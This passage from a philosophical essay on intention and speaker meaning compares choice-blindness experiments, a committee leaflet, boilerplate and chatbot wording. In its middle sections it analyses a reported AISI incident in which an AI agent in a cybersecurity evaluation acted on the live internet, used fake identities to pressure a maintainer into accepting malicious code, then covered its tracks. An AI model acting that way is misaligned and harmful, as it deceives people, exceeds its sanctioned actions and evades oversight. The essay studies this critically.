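Studies of "choice blindness" examine the reasons people give for their choices. In the original study, *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and chose the face they found more attractive in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice.

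Participants noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at once, and no more than 26% including those they reported later. Many explained a choice they hadn't made. Some cited a feature that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. A few participants gave reasons that still fitted their original choice, such as the woman's smile, when the woman in the photograph they were now holding looked solemn.

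The effect also extends to opinions people might be expected to know well. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave 160 people a survey about moral questions and secretly reversed two of the statements each person had rated. For example, a participant who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale appeared to have agreed that they should be allowed to. Among the participants, 69% accepted at least one reversal and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of a view they had just stated. Even when participants had chosen the most extreme rating, they missed 31.4% of the reversals. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013), Swedish voters detected no more than 22% of the changes to their answers about political issues.

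More recent work suggests that many participants notice the swap but don't mention it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues asked 41 people to choose from pairs of photographs on a computer and swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants reported 56.4% of the swaps immediately. The total rose to 92.1% after the researchers explained the trick and asked which pictures had been swapped.

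Someone who remembers a swap later may not have noticed it at the time, since they could work it out by recalling their original choice. But participants' pupils also widened during swaps they didn't immediately report, as pupils tend to when people are surprised. Of the ten participants who had said nothing during the experiment, nine thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight admitted giving reasons for choosing the picture they had been handed.

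Grassi and colleagues used a computer instead of a card trick and gave people five seconds to look at each swapped picture, so their results may not explain all the earlier ones. The results still suggest that people know more about their choices than the original study implied. On either explanation, people can give a fluent reason that has nothing to do with their choice. The surgeon's account of why she said "survive" needs checking against her behaviour, as a chatbot's does, although she may remember a real reason that she could give if pressed.

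### Text that nobody in particular intended

Text can be slanted even when everyone involved was paying attention. Suppose three hospital committee members are cutting a leaflet to fit one page. It mentions three unwelcome facts: the five-year survival rate, a common complication and the long recovery. Each member wants to keep a different one and drop the other two. They vote on one fact at a time, and each fact is voted out two to one. The leaflet now contains none of them, although every member wanted to keep one.

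The members intended their votes, but none of them intended the leaflet to be this reassuring. They can still read the leaflet, notice the slant and reconsider their decisions. If they read it and approve it, they have adopted the selection, even though none of them would have designed it.

A ghostwritten speech separates what a speaker means from the reason for the wording. If a hospital director reads out "90% survive" from a speech that an assistant wrote, the director means that 90% survive, but the assistant may have chosen the reassuring wording without the director ever thinking about it. If the assistant got the sentence from a chatbot and didn't think about the wording either, the director still means what the sentence says, but there may be no person whose reason explains the wording.

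Boilerplate (standard wording that people copy from one document to the next) can stay in use after the original reason for it is gone. A paragraph on a consent form may survive for decades because nobody complains about it. This is a slow, informal kind of selection, and it can favour soothing paragraphs over alarming ones without anybody choosing them because they soothe.

Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) applies functional explanations to groups as well as automated systems. Such an explanation fits the consent form if complaints did shape its wording, but it fits the committee less well, because the leaflet's overall slant resulted accidentally from how the members voted.

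### An agent with a person to persuade

An incident that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed in August 2026 challenges the distinction from the other side. AISI had given AI agents a difficult cybersecurity problem in a simulated network, deliberately allowing them to use the internet and switching off the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Of the 19 such actions, 17 involved Anthropic's Mythos 5.

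In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under another identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

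AISI had set the goal but never told the agent to deceive anyone. Having an assigned goal doesn't show that the agent lacked intentions. A salesman who makes up lies to meet his employer's targets still intends those lies.

The agent's behaviour also fits more of the conditions for speaker meaning than a chatbot's stock answer does. The malicious code resembles the planted handkerchief, because it could work only if the maintainer didn't realise what it was for. A request for approval is different, because the maintainer normally has to recognise it as a request before he can act on it. The agent hid its identity but not the fact that someone was making a request. It also kept pursuing its aim after a setback and adapted its plans, which is part of what Bratman expects of an intention.

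The agent may still have lacked an intention to deceive. It might have been following a pattern from accounts of human attackers in its training text, although human fraudsters learn from each other too. Nobody has shown that an internal representation of the maintainer's beliefs produced the messages. AISI can't say when, or how far, the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and describes the evidence so far as mixed. If the agent thought it was in a simulation, it may not have intended to deceive a real person, just as someone who lies to a character in a computer game doesn't, even if a human turns out to control the character.

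The agent had a hard task, and some prompts misled it into believing that no permitted solution existed. This may have encouraged the behaviour, but agents also acted this way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, so the incident shows that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

### When would the wording change?

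One test for all these cases is whether the source would change its wording if the facts stayed the same but the wording had the opposite effect on its audience. If it would, it also matters whether the change would come during the conversation, because the source took account of the effect, or only after someone revised the text or retrained the system.

If "survive" began to alarm patients and "die" to reassure them, the surgeon who wants consent would switch words as soon as she noticed. The surgeon with the fixed habit would keep his usual wording until somebody told him. The leaflet would stay the same until the committee met again, and the consent form would stay the same until enough people complained.

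In the earlier invented example of reward tuning, the chatbot said "survive" in 97% of the cases with good rates and 83% of those with poor ones. If raters came to prefer "die" by the same one point, the chatbot's wording would not change at first. Retraining the original model on the new ratings would lower the figures to about 35% and 8%. The chatbot's wording depends on the word's effect, but in this example only through training.

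People and machines both draw on earlier training, so the distinction depends on whether a representation of the effect on this listener now helps to produce the wording. If a patient told the chatbot that the word "survive" frightens him, it might avoid the word in its next sentence. It might do so only because training taught it to, but the surgeon also learned how to notice and calm a frightened person long before she met this patient.

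Lind's speakers do well on this test. They could have switched at once if the researchers had asked for the written word instead of the colour, so they controlled what they said even when they were wrong about it afterwards.

The agent that targeted the maintainer changed its approach when someone objected, which suggests that it was responding to its audience at the time. A proper test would repeat the task in a simulated project without real people. In some runs the maintainer would approve the code immediately, and in others extra supporters would make him more suspicious. An agent that used fake identities because of their effect on the maintainer should stop creating them in both situations, but not in response to an irrelevant change, such as a different project name.

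The test also helps show that the condition Pepp and her colleagues set for manipulation doesn't depend on whether deliberation or training produced the behaviour, since an influence can explain a behaviour through either.

### Degree, interpretation or kind

Dennett held that there is no fact about intention beyond what such tests could reveal. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he argued that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that has them. People do this when they play a chess computer, because it is far easier to predict its moves by assuming it wants to win than by tracing its circuits. Dennett accepted that even a thermostat has beliefs and desires in a very minimal way, and regarded the difference between it and a person as one of degree.

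On this view, the agent in AISI's report had something like an intention to win the maintainer's approval, because that assumption helps explain why it invented supporters and then hid what it had done. Assuming an intention helps much less in the patient's case, because "this chatbot usually says 'survive'" predicts the chatbot's answer just as well as "it wants to reassure him".

Piwek (2024), in *Are conversational large language models speakers?*, points out that philosophers have also questioned the everyday ideas used to distinguish people from models. He mentions Keith Frankish's criticism of our common-sense understanding of conscious experience, and Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's view that most of the reasons people give are rationalisations after the fact. This creates a dilemma for anyone who denies that models speak. If speaking requires a clear prior intention that the speaker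 can report accurately, a lot of human talk doesn't count as speaking either. But some AI agents may count as speakers if all that's required is behaviour that responds sensibly to goals and objections.

One response is to require something beyond behaviour for real intention. John Searle distinguished real intentionality from the "as-if" kind, as when people say that a dry lawn is thirsty. He also imagined a man who produces good Chinese replies by following rules but doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle held that a mental state must be at least potentially conscious to be about anything in its own right. The surgeon with the fixed habit meets this condition because he could become aware of what he is doing. If a model has no consciousness, then on Searle's view its deception is only as-if deception, however flexible it is.

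The experiments on people don't contradict Searle's position, because a conscious being can still be wrong about what it said or chose. But his position makes intention very hard to check, because an agent could pass every version of the test above and Searle could still consistently deny that it intended anything.

Piwek instead requires a speaker to care how others judge what it says. When he disputed two chatbots' answers to a multiplication problem, Gemini always gave in, even when it had been right, and ChatGPT offered to recalculate each time. He thought neither behaved like someone who cared about the conversation. Two years later, AISI's agent responded to a challenge more purposefully, so a weak response to objections no longer reliably identifies a machine. Butlin and Viebahn would still call the maintainer's refusal a sanction only if it was bad for the agent, and the agent's behaviour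 doesn't show that it was.

The human cases and the agent support Dennett's view that planning, adapting to an audience and explaining oneself accurately all come in degrees, and that people sometimes do them badly. These cases cannot establish whether consciousness or having something at stake adds a difference in kind.

### What the remaining differences affect

The table compares each case with the surgeon who deliberately says "survive" to get consent.

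| Case | Difference that remains | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers in Lind's experiment | They controlled their words but were sometimes wrong about what they had said | How far to trust a speaker's own account |
| Committee leaflet | No member aimed at the overall slant, though all could have noticed it | Blame, which would be for carelessness rather than scheming |
| Chatbot that says "survive" by default | The word's effect shaped training but may play no part in the conversation | The patient's inferences, and regulation of how developers train and test models |
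| AISI's agent | It may not have believed the maintainer was real, and may have had nothing to lose | Blame |

These differences hardly affect the meaning of the words. An AI agent's false claim to be an independent user is as false as a fraudster's, at least if model text has its ordinary meaning.

Assuming that there is intention behind an output can help readers or mislead them. A maintainer who assumes a pushy contributor has a hidden aim will be better prepared for its next move, even if Searle is right that the aim isn't real. A patient who assumes the chatbot chose "survive" because of something it knows about his case may become too confident.

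Blame depends more on what the agent understood. Even if it understood nothing, we can still hold people responsible. AISI accepts that its own choices partly enabled the behaviour, that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, and that it had no system designed to monitor the evaluation as it ran.

AISI is now restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and checking that agents can solve their tasks by the intended route. It can do this without deciding whether the agent had intentions. Regulators would still need to know when a system takes account of its audience, because a slant fixed by training will tend to appear in repeated tests before release, but a tactic that an agent devises for one person may appear only while it is dealing with that person.
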